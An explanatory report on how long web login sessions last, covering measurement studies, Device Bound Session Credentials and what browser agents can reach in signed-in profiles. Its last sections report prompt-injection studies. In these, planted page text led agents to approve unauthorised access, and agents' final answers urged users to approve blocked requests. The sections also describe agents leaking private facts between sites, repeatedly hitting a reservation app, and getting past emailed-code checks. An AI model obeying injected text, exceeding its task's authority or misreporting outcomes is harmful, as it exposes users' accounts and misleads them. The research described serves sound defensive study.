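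Critics also worry that frequent prompts make people careless. Someone who types the same password 11 times a day is unlikely to check the address bar each time, so they are more likely to fall for a fake login page. One reason NIST gives for having sessions at all is that constant requests for credentials encourage workarounds, such as storing the credentials for reuse. Tommie's plan to choose a weaker password for his Google account is another example, though he had to log in only every two weeks.

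The argument about fake pages is strongest for passwords and one-time codes, which people can type into the wrong site. Security keys don't have this weakness, because they check which site is requesting the login. NIST requires services at level 2 to offer at least one method that resists fake pages. It also lets them require only one kind of proof after an idle timeout, so a user might only have to touch a fingerprint reader.

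For most sites, a daily absolute limit seems a better trade-off than a 15-minute idle limit. It requires one login a day, and a copied cookie stops working within a day, though a thief can still use it before then. The shortest idle limits make more sense on shared computers, or where someone could do serious harm with a few minutes of access.

### Warnings and more time

A short limit is harder on people who read or type slowly or use a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud). The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, covers time limits in its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. To meet even the lowest level of the guidelines, a site with a time limit must generally let users turn it off, lengthen it to at least ten times the default, or extend it when it is about to run out. A site that chooses the last option must warn users, give them at least 20 seconds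 to extend the limit with a simple action such as pressing a key, and let them do so at least ten times.

The guidelines exempt time limits longer than 20 hours, real-time events such as auctions, and limits that a site can't extend without defeating the purpose of the activity. They aren't legally binding by themselves, but many countries' accessibility laws rely on them.

An EU bank can follow the guidelines without breaking the five-minute rule, because responding to a warning counts as activity. If the warning appears 20 seconds before the session would end, a customer who takes 20 minutes to read a list of payments and responds to each warning at once would see it four times, after 4:40, 9:20, 14:00 and 18:40. A browser agent could also respond to the warning, so a response doesn't prove that the customer is still there.

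Absolute timeouts are harder to reconcile with the guidelines. NIST's 24-hour limit at level 2 is exempt because it is longer than 20 hours, but its 12-hour limit at level 3 isn't, and logging in again with a security key is hardly a simple action. A service would probably have to argue that the 12-hour limit is essential for security. NIST allows services to warn users before either kind of timeout but doesn't require it.

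The Council of the EU's draft of the new payments law would require payment companies to give every customer, including disabled and older people, a free method of strong authentication that suits their situation. In general, companies couldn't make authentication depend on owning a smartphone. The draft's article on accessible authentication has no rule on timeouts, although early timeouts are hardest on customers who need several minutes to log in.

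## What studies have measured about how sessions end

Regulations, help pages and cookie policies state when a session should end, but finding out when it actually ends requires logging in, waiting, and trying the old cookies again. The studies described here test, for example, whether logging out or changing the password ends a session on the server, and whether a copied cookie works in another browser. None of them measures how long account logins last across email providers, social networks, shops and banks.

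### Why lifetimes are hard to measure

Calzavara, Jonker and colleagues point out in *Measuring Web Session Security at Scale* that a login cookie can expire long before the server discards the session. Researchers can easily collect cookie expiry dates in bulk, but to find the server's own limit, they have to send the cookie and see whether the site still accepts it.

Sending a request to test whether a session is still valid may change the result, because under sliding expiration a request can restart the idle timer. Suppose a site ends sessions after 14 idle days, and a researcher checks one login every morning for a year. The site accepts the cookie each time, so the researcher concludes that logins last at least a year. That is correct for a login used every day, but the checks don't reveal the idle timeout. A customer who returns after 15 days away has to log in again.

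Researchers also need accounts on the sites they study. For *The Cookie Hunter*, Drakonakis, Ioannidis and Polakis wrote a program that registers accounts automatically. It found a way to sign up at 168,594 sites but got a working account at only about 14% of them. At least 19,000 of the others used Google's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The researchers registered by hand at some of the most popular sites, but others required a phone number or a US Social Security number.

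Measuring a one-year login also requires a test account that lasts the whole year, and the site may block it before then. *Shepherd* (Jonker, Kalkman and colleagues, 2018) used two Facebook accounts to log in to other sites, and Facebook blocked both. One was blocked for inappropriate posts, which the study's program had made by clicking share buttons, and the other for suspicious behaviour.

### A separate login for each waiting time

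A sound test would use each login only once, because a request may renew it. For every site, the researcher would open seven fresh logins, save the cookies from each, and leave them alone. The researcher would then test one login after an hour and one each after 1, 7, 14, 30, 90 and 365 days, by requesting a page that only a logged-in user can open, such as the account settings. Chen (2014), in *Convenience over safety*, used such pages to tell whether a login had worked.

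If the site accepts the 14-day login and refuses the 30-day one, the limit is between 14 and 30 days. The researcher can't tell from these logins whether it is an idle timeout or an absolute one, since a 20-day timeout of either kind would give the same results. The researcher therefore keeps an eighth login active by visiting the site regularly and saving every renewed cookie. This keeps the idle timeout from running out, so if that session ends, the most likely cause is an absolute timeout.

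Four invented sites show how the two series work together:

| The site's real limits | Seven waiting logins | Active login | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle timeout of 20 days | Work up to 14 days, fail from 30 | Still works after a year | Idle timeout of 14 to 30 days; no absolute timeout within a year |
| Idle timeout of 20 days, absolute timeout of 60 | Work up to 14 days, fail from 30 | Ends on day 60 | Idle timeout of 14 to 30 days; absolute timeout of 60 days |
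| Absolute timeout of 60 days | Work up to 30 days, fail from 90 | Ends on day 60 | Absolute timeout of 60 days; idle timeout longer than 30 days, or none |
| None | All work | Still works after a year | No limit of either kind within a year |

The first two sites look identical until day 60, when the active login ends at one of them.

The gap between the active login's visits should be less than half the longest wait that the site has accepted, because some software, such as ASP.NET Core, doesn't extend a session when a visit comes in the first half of the idle window. At a bank, even the one-hour login would probably fail, so the researcher would need a second set of waits, perhaps 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 minutes.

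Browsers delete cookies on their expiry date, so the researcher should also store the cookies outside the browser and give them a later date before each test. Otherwise, a login form on day 90 might appear only because the browser had no cookies left to send. Comparing the original expiry date with the test results then shows whether the browser or the server would have ended the login first.

A site may refuse copied cookies from a session that hasn't expired, either because it flagged the test computer as suspicious or because the copying went wrong. To check, the researcher can log in again after each refusal, copy the new cookies in the same way and try them at once. If the site refuses those too, the problem is the method. The researcher can also compare logins of different ages. If the 7-day login fails and the 14-day login works, something other than a time limit must have ended the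 7-day one.

Each login should have its own account, in case a new login ends the older ones. A study of 100 sites would then need 800 accounts, eight per site, and take a year to produce results.

### Old cookies after logout

Logout is easier to test because the session should end at once. For their 2021 study, Calzavara and colleagues took usernames and passwords for 56,437 sites from BugMeNot, where people share logins so that others needn't register. Many of these logins were out of date. Their program logged in to 6,766 sites and identified the cookies that kept the user logged in on 6,124 of them.

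Logging out was hard to automate. Some sites hid the logout button in a menu, and others required confirmation. Some had banned the shared account and blocked every button on the page, including the logout button. The program logged out of 3,302 sites. It sent the old cookies back immediately after logging out, then every minute for up to five minutes, and once more after ten days.

| When the site stopped accepting the old cookies | Sites | Share of the 3,302 |
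|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2,601 | 79% |
| Within five minutes | 97 | 3% |
| Between five minutes and ten days | 135 | 4% |
| Not within ten days | 469 | 14% |

Calzavara and colleagues report the last figure as 8% in their summary because they divide by all 6,124 sites. But the program never logged out of 2,822 of them, so 14% is the better estimate. After logout, 230 sites left a username, email address or password in the browser, where the next person to use the computer could find it. That is 7% of the sites where the program did log out, although the summary reports 4%, again dividing by all 6,124.

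At the 469 sites, a thief with a copy of the cookie could still open the account ten days after the user logged out. One was Flattr, a service for small donations. More popular sites did no better. Of the 169 tested sites in the top 10,000, 32 (19%) still accepted the old cookies after ten days.

The results also give some indication of how long sessions last. At 604 sites, the session was still open five minutes after logout, so logging out had probably done nothing on the server. The program then sent nothing for ten days, which in effect tested the idle timeout, and the session survived at 469 of these sites (78%). This is only a rough guide to other sites, since developers who forget to end sessions at logout may also be careless about time limits.

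Two earlier studies found proper logouts at 69% of 64 sites in 2012 and at 50% of 149 sites in 2016. Calzavara and colleagues found them at 79% of the sites in their own sample and saw signs of improvement, but the three samples differ too much to establish a trend.

### Sites missing from the sample

People share logins they don't mind strangers using, which rules out most bank, shop and social media accounts. According to Jonker and colleagues, BugMeNot also doesn't accept logins for banks, pay-per-view sites or age-restricted sites, and it removes any site if its owner asks. Calzavara and colleagues' sample therefore has a larger share of technology and entertainment sites than the web as a whole, and a smaller share of business sites.

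This bias can have a large effect. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, Jonker and colleagues judged 24.7% of the BugMeNot sites vulnerable to simple cookie theft over a network, but only 4.7% of the sites they entered through a Facebook login. They warned readers not to extend the BugMeNot results to the rest of the web. If logout follows the same pattern, far fewer than 14% of large shops and banks would keep a session open after the user logs out, but neither study tested this.

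Sharing could also bias the logout result in the other direction. If a stranger changed the password of a shared account during the ten days, the site might have ended a session that would otherwise have lasted.

### Sessions after a password change

Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, studied more prominent sites, starting with the 402 highest-ranked in a popularity list. They opened free accounts between September 2024 and February 2025 and were able to keep them at 111 sites. They then changed the password at the 96 sites that let logged-in users do so, and reset it at the 109 with a procedure for forgotten passwords.

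| Message to the user | Password change, 96 sites | Password reset, 109 sites |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions end | 8 (8%) | 7 (6%) |
| Some sessions end, but not the user's own | 12 (13%) | 4 (4%) |

Someone with a stolen cookie could lose access at sites in either row. If no site is counted in both rows, 20 of the 96 sites (21%) told users that changing their password would end at least some other sessions.

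These figures may understate how often a new password locks out a thief. Krause and colleagues counted what sites told their users, and their protocol has no step for replaying an old cookie to see if it still works, so a site that ended every other session without telling the user would not appear in the table. Another 21 sites logged out the browser in use without warning after a password change, and some may have ended the user's other sessions too.

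A researcher could test this directly in a few minutes by logging in to the same account in two browsers, changing the password in one, and reloading the account settings in the other. The second browser should be logged out at that point, and should still be logged out after the researcher logs in again in the first. The second check matters because LinkedIn's old sessions apparently ended only after that new login in 2011.

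Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to assume that changing a password may leave old sessions open. After a suspected theft, users should also sign out on all devices, if the site has that option.

### Age checks replayed after a week

In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) used part of the design described above to study age checks on adult sites rather than account logins. These sites store a cookie after the check so that the visitor doesn't have to repeat it. At 26 sites that required no account, the researchers passed the check, saved the cookies, and restored them after 24 hours and again after seven days. Where necessary, they extended the cookies' expiry dates so that only the server could reject them.

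The proof of age expired within 24 hours at 14 sites. At one site it worked after a day but not after a week. At the other 11, its lifetime was between 100 days and a year.

Lavermicocca and colleagues report that all 26 sites enforced the expiry on the server. This is convincing for the 15 sites where the limit fell within the seven-day test. The test could not show what the other 11 servers do after 100 days or a year, and the lifetimes stated for those sites presumably come from the cookies themselves. The researchers also seem to have used the same cookies for both tests, so at a site with sliding expiration, the request after 24 hours could have extended the period they were trying to measure.

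They also tried the cookies on several devices and internet addresses at once. Ten sites checked for such duplicates, and 16 did not.

### Copied logins in another browser

In a 2014 student project at Princeton, Chen tested whether copied login cookies would still work. His program logged in to 55 popular sites and copied the persistent cookies to a second browser profile on the same computer, which was then logged in at 42 of the sites. When he moved the cookies to a remote computer with a different operating system and internet address, 33 sites accepted them.

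The 22 failures on the remote computer could have had causes other than the sites detecting the copying. Chen copied only persistent cookies, and his program may have missed the "remember me" box at some sites. The connection to the remote computer could also have failed. The 33 successes are firmer evidence, because in each case the copied cookies opened a page that required a login.

LinkedIn required an emailed code when Chen's program entered the correct password on the remote computer, but let the program in without one when it presented the copied cookie on the same computer. LinkedIn evidently checked for an unfamiliar computer at login but not during the session.

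Drakonakis and colleagues repeated the experiment by hand in 2019 at 30 sites, 20 of them among the 1,000 most popular. They copied cookies to another machine with a different browser setup, on another part of the network. This gave them full access to the account at 21 sites and partial access at seven. They saw signs of a check on the machine itself only at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

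Both experiments suggest that most of the sites tested accepted a copied cookie from an unfamiliar computer. They don't show how long the copy would have kept working, and sites may have added checks since. Chen also left out banks because he couldn't open accounts there with an invented identity.

### Stolen cookies that still work

The researchers copied cookies from their own test accounts, so these experiments don't show what share of the cookies in a thief's collection still open an account when someone finds them.

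A count of unexpired cookies could be higher or lower than the number that still work, because an expiry date doesn't show whether the server still accepts the cookie. To find out, whoever found the cookies would have to send each one to its site and enter a stranger's account. Narang did this with LinkedIn cookies in 2011, but his four successes don't give a rate. A site that keeps session records could look up each cookie on a list of stolen ones and count the sessions still open, without entering anyone's account.

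## Device Bound Session Credentials: short cookies inside long sessions

Most of the sites in the copying experiments accepted a copied login cookie from an unfamiliar computer. Google designed Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a protocol between browsers and websites, to make such copies useless within minutes. The site gives the browser a cookie that lasts only a few minutes, and the browser can renew it only with a secret key that never leaves the computer. The user notices nothing, and the login can last as long as before.

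### From the login to the next cookie

The browser creates a private key, which produces signatures, and a matching public key, which lets the site check them but not produce them. On Windows, Chrome keeps the private key in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs on request but doesn't release the key. On a Mac it uses a similar component, the Secure Enclave.

Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Google's guide for developers, sets out the procedure:

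1. The user logs in as usual. The site sends an ordinary cookie, which lasts 30 days in Rubery's example, and invites the browser to register a key.
2. Chrome creates a new key pair for this session and sends the public key to the site.
3. The site stores the public key with the session and replaces the 30-day cookie with one that lasts ten minutes.
4. Once that cookie has expired, Chrome holds back the user's next request and first contacts a refresh endpoint, an address on the site that exists for renewals.
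5. The site answers with a challenge, a string for the browser to sign.
6. The chip signs the challenge, and Chrome sends the signature back. If it matches the stored public key, the site issues another ten-minute cookie, and Chrome releases the request it was holding.

Between refreshes, the site checks the short cookie as it would any other login cookie. The arrangement resembles OAuth's short access tokens, except that a key nobody can copy replaces the refresh token. Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that Chrome can also renew the cookie in the background shortly before it expires. He suggests a lifetime of three to five minutes at most. The chip limits how much shorter the lifetime can be, because it accepts only a limited number of signing requests. On the demonstration site he describes in *Introducing dbsc.dev*, he couldn't go below three minutes without reaching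 that limit.

Reviewers at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) preferred a simpler building block that let the site, rather than the browser, decide when to refresh, and predicted that Google's design would be harder to adapt later. In the discussion under *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), Arnar Birgisson of Google replied that where one login system serves many applications, changing all of them isn't feasible. When the browser initiates refreshes, most of a site's code can stay as it is.

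### Ten minutes inside six months

Suppose a site ends sessions 180 days after login and has no idle timeout. Anna logs in at 09:00 on 1 March 2026 and uses the site for an hour every morning. Her browser receives six ten-minute cookies a day, or 1,080 by the time the session ends on 28 August, but she types her password only once.

At 09:06 on 10 June, malware copies the cookie that the site issued at 09:00. A thief on another computer can use it until 09:10. After that, the site requires a signature that the thief can't produce, while Anna's browser gets a new cookie and stays logged in. With an ordinary login cookie, the thief could have used the account for another 79 days.

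The site has to enforce the ten-minute limit on its server, because a thief can ignore the cookie's expiry date. Even then, a thief who acts at once has time to download a lot of data.

At noon, Anna's profile contains no valid login cookie for this site, but if she opens the site, Chrome refreshes the cookie and she is logged in. Someone who judged her logins by the cookies' expiry dates would miss this one. With ordinary cookies, the same method tends to overstate how long a login lasts.

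The browser keeps a record of the bound session. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), recommends that this record survive a restart. The browser extends the record's expiry date at each refresh, and the draft suggests using the maximum cookie lifetime. A regular visitor never reaches that limit, just as with a cookie that the site keeps renewing. A site with an idle timeout also has to decide whether a background refresh counts as activity.

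### When a refresh fails

Chrome may skip a refresh if the chip is busy or returns an error, or if the refresh endpoint doesn't respond. It then sends the user's request without the short cookie. If the site keeps a separate long-lived cookie, Chrome still sends that. If the ten-minute cookie replaced the 30-day cookie, as in the steps above, the request arrives without any login cookie and the user probably gets a login form.

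Rubery suggests the second arrangement because it lets a site distinguish a temporary failure from a visitor who isn't logged in. The site would still require the short cookie for sensitive operations, and the protection depends on how strictly it does this. An email provider that opened the inbox to anyone with the long-lived cookie would gain very little from DBSC, since a thief could copy that cookie and ignore the short one.

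Under the draft standard, a browser that skips refreshing the short-lived cookie adds a header to its request giving the reason, such as an unreachable refresh endpoint. A thief's software can add the same header, so the header isn't a good reason for a site to grant full access.

Browsers without DBSC ignore the invitation to register and keep the ordinary cookie. Introducing the protocol therefore doesn't lock their users out, but a site has to accept sessions with no key. A programming error can also leave a session without a key, and nobody may notice. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes such an error at Report URI, a service that collects security reports from websites. Report URI at first stored each public key in the same record as the rest of the session. The browser registered its key while it was also loading the account page, and the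 page load could overwrite the record with an older copy that lacked the key. The site then accepted the ordinary cookie, even though its logs showed a successful registration.

Report URI also had the kind of false alarms that occur with single-use remember-me tokens. In one case, a page sent a request with the old cookie 205 milliseconds into a refresh that took 1,235 milliseconds. The site treated the cookie as stolen and logged the user out. Helme fixed this by accepting the previous cookie until its original expiry time.

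A signature helps with another false alarm, one that looked the same as a theft in Jaspan's design. If a browser signs an outdated challenge, the valid signature still proves that the request came from the computer with the key. Helme's software used to end the session when this happened, but now it sends a new challenge.

### Which browsers and sites use it

Google announced DBSC in April 2024. It was then testing a prototype with Google accounts and estimated that about 60% of Windows PCs had a suitable chip, according to Tweakers' *Google Chrome experimenteert met alternatief voor authenticatiecookies*. Two public trials for other websites followed, and the second was due to end in early February 2026.

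Google's accounts of the release differ slightly, probably because the rollout was gradual. *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* (Rubery) names Chrome 145, while *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced public availability in Chrome 146 on 9 April. Google's release notes for businesses, quoted in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* (Helme), describe a gradual rollout that began with version 145 on Windows and version 147 on Macs.

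In *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (28 May 2026), Google announced that DBSC was generally available for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. It covers workplace and personal accounts, and neither users nor administrators can turn it off. But it applies only to new logins. People who were already signed in have to sign out and back in to be protected, according to Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding*. Workspace users with the default 14-day limit would do that within two weeks anyway, but someone who never signs out of personal Gmail could keep an unprotected session for much longer.

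Support on Macs is less clear. Helme found that Google had placed his Mac in a comparison group, with the software that creates the keys switched off, so having a current version of Chrome doesn't guarantee support. TechRepublic's *Google Chrome’s New Feature Takes Aim at Cookie Theft, Account Hijacking* gives version 148 as the minimum on a Mac, but Google's help page for Workspace lists only Windows.

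Microsoft (2026) lists DBSC as a feature of Edge 147. Helme later wrote that only Chrome implemented it, but Microsoft's release notes seem the better source on Edge. Firefox and Safari don't support it. In February 2026, Chrome's developers recorded no position from either browser's makers. By October, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025) described Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as opposed.

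Google is the only very large operator that has clearly put DBSC into general use. Okta, the login company, took part in the trials, but that doesn't show that it uses DBSC for its customers' sessions now. Report URI has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) says he believes it is one of the first sites outside Google to do so. If he is right, few large social networks, shops or banks could have been using it by then. He found that 67.7% of Report URI's active sessions had a key. Most of its users are developers and security specialists, so the share may well be lower on an ordinary site.

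Device Bound Session Credentials may become easier to adopt as web frameworks add support. Microsoft's .NET 11 includes an experimental version for ASP.NET Core (Balliauw, 2026, *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*).

### Google's claim of less theft

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions since Google introduced an early version. They give no figure and don't explain how Google counted thefts or what it compared them with.

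A reduction in thefts is plausible, because a cookie that expires in minutes is of little use to thieves who collect cookies and sell them later. But thieves may have moved on to sessions without a key, so thefts from protected sessions could fall while the total stayed the same. Comparison groups like the one Helme found on his Mac would allow a fairer test if Google published the number of thefts in each group.

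### An agent in the user's browser and an agent in the cloud

DBSC doesn't stop someone from using the session on the computer that holds the key. The W3C's draft lists this among the protocol's non-goals and adds that any program running as the user can probably still obtain signatures. Malware present at login may also bind the session to a key the attacker controls. Chrome's developers hope that malware, once "forced to act locally", will be easier to detect.

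When a browser agent opens the site in Anna's own Chrome, Chrome signs the challenge automatically, and Anna doesn't have to touch a fingerprint reader or approve anything. The W3C's draft says this is deliberate and contrasts it with WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys and security keys, which requires the user to take part. The signature proves to the site that the request came from Anna's computer, but doesn't show who or what was operating it.

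A cloud browser runs on a server, often one that belongs to the agent's provider. If Anna gives it copies of her cookies, the outcome depends on whether her sessions have a key:

| Where the agent works | Ordinary session | Session bound to Anna's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's own browser | Works until the session ends | Works until the session ends, with automatic refreshes |
| Cloud browser with copies of her cookies | Works until the session ends, unless the site detects the copy | Works for up to ten minutes, then needs a new login |

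The second row assumes that the site doesn't accept a long-lived cookie as a fallback. A program on Anna's computer could also forward each new cookie to the cloud, but only while her computer was running. The AI model's location doesn't matter, so a model on a distant server that sends clicks to Anna's own browser gets the same cookie refreshes as she does.

Anna could instead log in inside the cloud browser, which would start a separate session there. That would work at most sites, with or without a key. Helme points out that a site can't tell whether a key is in a security chip, because the protocol sends no proof of where the browser keeps it. Some employers' accounts would be an exception, because Google lets Workspace administrators require a bound session for particular applications and, after a grace period, blocks users on unsupported platforms. Under the requirements on Google's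 help page, a cloud browser running on Linux would be blocked even if Anna had logged in there herself. Her agent would have to work in Chrome on a Windows PC with a suitable chip, probably her own.

DBSC may also lead sites to keep people logged in longer. Delitz, writing for a company that sells login software, argues that businesses can consider longer sessions once thieves can't renew a copied cookie elsewhere. He adds that sites still need time limits because of stolen laptops and malware that stays on the device. If a site lengthened its sessions, an agent in the user's own browser would get the same extra time.

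## What an agent finds in a signed-in browser profile

An agent that works in its user's own browser can use every live session there, including those that Chrome renews with a hardware-bound key. *Open Sesame!*, a commentary on such products, describes three: Perplexity's Comet, a complete browser with a built-in agent; Claude in Chrome, an extension from Anthropic; and OpenAI's Chrome extension for its coding agent, Codex. How much any of them can reach depends largely on how many logins the user has left open.

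### Estimating the number of open accounts

The model used earlier for sliding sessions also gives an estimate of open accounts. Suppose the user visits account *i* at random times, *rᵢ* times a day on average, and the site ends the session after *Tᵢ* days without a visit. The account is live at a given moment if the user has visited it at least once in the preceding *Tᵢ* days. The chance of no visit in that period is e^(−rᵢTᵢ), so the expected number of live accounts is

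*N = Σ (1 − e^(−rᵢTᵢ))*

with one term for each account. The sum is correct even if the visits are connected, for example because the user opens several sites in one sitting.

For someone with 50 accounts who visits each of them once a month on average, the formula gives these figures:

| Idle window at every site | Chance that a given account is live | Live accounts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.03% | 0.02 |
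| 14 days | 37% | 19 |
| 90 days | 95% | 48 |
| One year | Over 99.99% | 50 |

An agent that started work at a random moment would find no open session about 98 times in 100 with a 15-minute window, but would find practically all sessions open with a one-year window.

Few people use all their accounts equally often. A more realistic mix might be five accounts that the person opens daily, ten weekly, 15 monthly and 20 about once a year:

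| Average visits | Accounts | Live with a 14-day window | Live with a one-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Weekly | 10 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| Monthly | 15 | 5.6 | 15.0 |
| Once a year | 20 | 0.8 | 12.6 |
| All | 50 | 20 | 43 |

Going from two weeks to a year adds about 23 open sessions, and 12 of those are at sites the person hardly ever visits.

The formula assumes that every visit renews the session, that no site has an absolute timeout, and that the user never logs out or clears cookies. None of these assumptions fully holds for real profiles, so the estimate is probably too high, by an amount that depends on the site. If a site ends every session *A* days after login, however active the user is, the account is live for *A* days and then logged out until the next visit, which comes 1/*r* days later on average. It is therefore live for a fraction *A*/(*A* + 1/*r*) of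 the time. With a 14-day limit and monthly visits, about 16 of the 50 accounts would be live instead of 19.

### Four accounts after a day, a month and six months

Suppose Anna uses her email, a social network, a shop and a bank on 1 March 2026 and then stops using her laptop. The session limits below are invented but resemble those described earlier.

| Account | Idle timeout | 2 March | 1 April | 1 September |
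|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | One year | Live | Live | Live |
| Social network | One year | Live | Live | Live |
| Shop | 90 days | Live | Live | Ended on 30 May |
| Bank | Five minutes | Ended | Ended | Ended |

Someone who opened the laptop on 1 September could read and search Anna's email and send messages from her address. If her provider followed Google's rules, they would have to pass another identity check before changing the password or downloading all her data. On the social network, they could probably read her private messages and post in her name. Until 30 May, they could also have looked up her past orders at the shop, and paid with a saved card unless the shop asked for the password first.

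The bank would show a login form on all three dates. Under the EU rules described earlier, a password alone might let someone see Anna's balance on the first two dates, but it would rarely be enough to pay a stranger.

The sessions Anna started on 1 March give the same access later, however she logged in. According to OWASP's guidance, quoted in TinyFish's *The weight of being logged in*, a session token is "temporarily equivalent to the strongest authentication method used by the application". If Anna logged in to her email with a security key in March, an agent that uses the same session in September doesn't need the key.

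### Reopening a session that has ended

An agent may also be able to get into the shop account, even though the session ended on 30 May. On 1 September, it could request a password-reset link, open the link from the inbox that is still signed in, and choose a new password. A second factor sent by email wouldn't stop it. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity showed that a browser agent could get past such checks by waiting for the emailed codes, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*.

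The browser may also have saved the shop's password, and some agents can read saved passwords directly. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of security in web agents, describes a test set-up in which researchers built one tool to operate the browser and another to read the Chrome profile, including decrypted logins, bookmarks and browsing history. The researchers kept the profile from one task to the next to imitate a computer in long use. A commercial agent may have no tool for reading the profile, but it can still submit a login form that the browser has filled in.

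A long-used profile can also make an agent look more like a human. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested agents against several systems that websites use to keep programs out, and the clearest result was for reCAPTCHA v3, a Google service that scores how likely a visitor is to be human. In a Chrome profile tied to an established Gmail account, with its accumulated cookies and history, agents got through in 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, and successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0. In private windows and in a profile with a newly created account, they scored 0.1 and never got through. Being logged in was not enough by itself, so the profile's past use seems to have made the difference.

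The estimate of live accounts probably overstates the number of live sessions, but if the user's main email account is open, an agent could reach more accounts than the estimate includes.

### Forgotten sessions and scheduled visits

In the mixed example, 13 of the 20 accounts that the person opens once a year are signed in at any moment if the sites allow a year between visits. The person may have forgotten most of them. An agent looking for an old invoice or hotel booking could open any of those sites and act as the account's owner, who would see no password prompt as a reminder that the account exists.

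An agent that visits a site on a schedule can also stop sessions from expiring. Suppose Anna logs in to a tax website once a year and the site ends sessions after 14 idle days, so her account is open for about 4% of the year. If she asks an agent to check for new letters every Monday, and each check renews the session, the account stays open until her next tax return. If the agent did this for all 50 accounts in the mixed example, all 50 would stay open after Anna next logged in to each, instead of about 20.

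Companies are starting to sell agents for this kind of recurring work. OpenAI's "dots" carry out tasks without supervision, and each has its own computer and browser in the cloud, according to Information Age's *OpenAI unveils autonomous agents days after Australia apology* (2026). A user might notice open sessions on their own laptop, but the sessions a dot keeps alive would be in its cloud browser. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists cookie lifetime among the developer decisions that can harm users' privacy, and warns that many agent developers have no experience with browser privacy.

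An agent's visits can be very frequent. In September 2026, an assistant called Instinct tried to get its user a table through Resy, a restaurant reservation app. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* quotes CNN as reporting that it contacted Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day". At 200 requests an hour, the average gap is 18 seconds, which would keep even a bank's five-minute session open. Resy deactivated the account and later reinstated it. A shorter session would have made little difference, because Instinct keeps its users' credentials and can log in again. (Fingerprint sells software that detects such agents, so it has an interest in the story.)

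### From text on one site to action on another

A browser's same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading pages on another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that this protection relies on a human to decide what passes between sites. A browser agent reads a page on one site and then acts on another. If it mistakes text on the page for instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, whoever wrote that text can influence what the agent does in the user's other accounts.

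Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added AI in January and February 2026. They showed that a malicious page could use the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to obtain content from another site embedded in the page. The other site had to allow embedding and have loose cookie settings, so many sites would not have been exposed. OpenAI declined a report of the attack because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for such an attack, provided the prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their AI fewer powers and were safer.

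*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 would approve access that their user had never mentioned. Its test server hosted pages from several pretend sites, all of which treated the agent's browser as logged in. In one scenario, the agent only had to read a page and summarise the next steps. The page included two sentences, planted by a third party, about an access request on another site. In the other scenario, the agent had to complete some setup work, and the planted text gave it a web address to which a service would then send the account's billing events.

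| Condition | Runs in which an action outside the task went through |
|---|---|
| Planted text, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Same task, harmless text | 0 of 92 |
| Planted text, with a written policy for the model (Claude Haiku 4.5 only) | 7 of 10 |
| Planted text, with a check by the service | 0 of 70 |

Under the written policy, only the user's task could authorise an approval, and the model was not to trust text on web pages. The model still approved access in seven of ten runs. When the pages' labels made it clearer who had written what, it approved access in only one of ten. A developer who tested the policy on the more clearly labelled pages would have overestimated how well it worked.

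The check that stopped every attack ran in the service, independently of the model. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the user's task authorised, and it refused anything else. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs. The check also allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it. Ordinary websites have no such list and often can't detect an agent, so this defence isn't ready for general use.

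Hossen compares the agent to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another, without checking that the two belong together. Here, the authority comes from Anna's session and the target from a stranger's text. When the user's task named one account and the page asked for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all eight of its runs.

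The attack's perfect success rate without a defence was measured with direct wording in plain view. On other pages, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved access in four of ten runs, and in none when the text was less direct and less prominent. The test server also did not require a password to approve access. A site that required one would give the user a chance to stop the agent, unless the browser filled in the password.

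A short session wouldn't reliably limit the damage from such an approval. An app that gains access through OAuth can receive its own refresh token, which may keep working after Anna's session ends. She would have to find the app in her account settings and remove it, and she might not know to look, since an agent's own report isn't reliable. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service blocked an access request, the agent's final answer told the user to approve it.

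### Private facts carried between sites

An agent can also pass information between accounts even when it reads no malicious text. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an agent learns something private on one site and then has to choose between options on another. In one scenario, the agent reads a membership list and finds that its user belongs to a trade union. It then registers the user for a community event, whose website offers registration through several organisations or without one. If the agent registers through the union, the event's operator can see the affiliation in the site's log.

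Every task included an instruction not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details, and the agent could always complete the task by choosing a general option that revealed nothing. The researchers ran 9,760 sessions across 20 scenarios and six AI models. In 7,630 of these, the agent visited the first site and learned the fact. In the others, it went straight to the second site.

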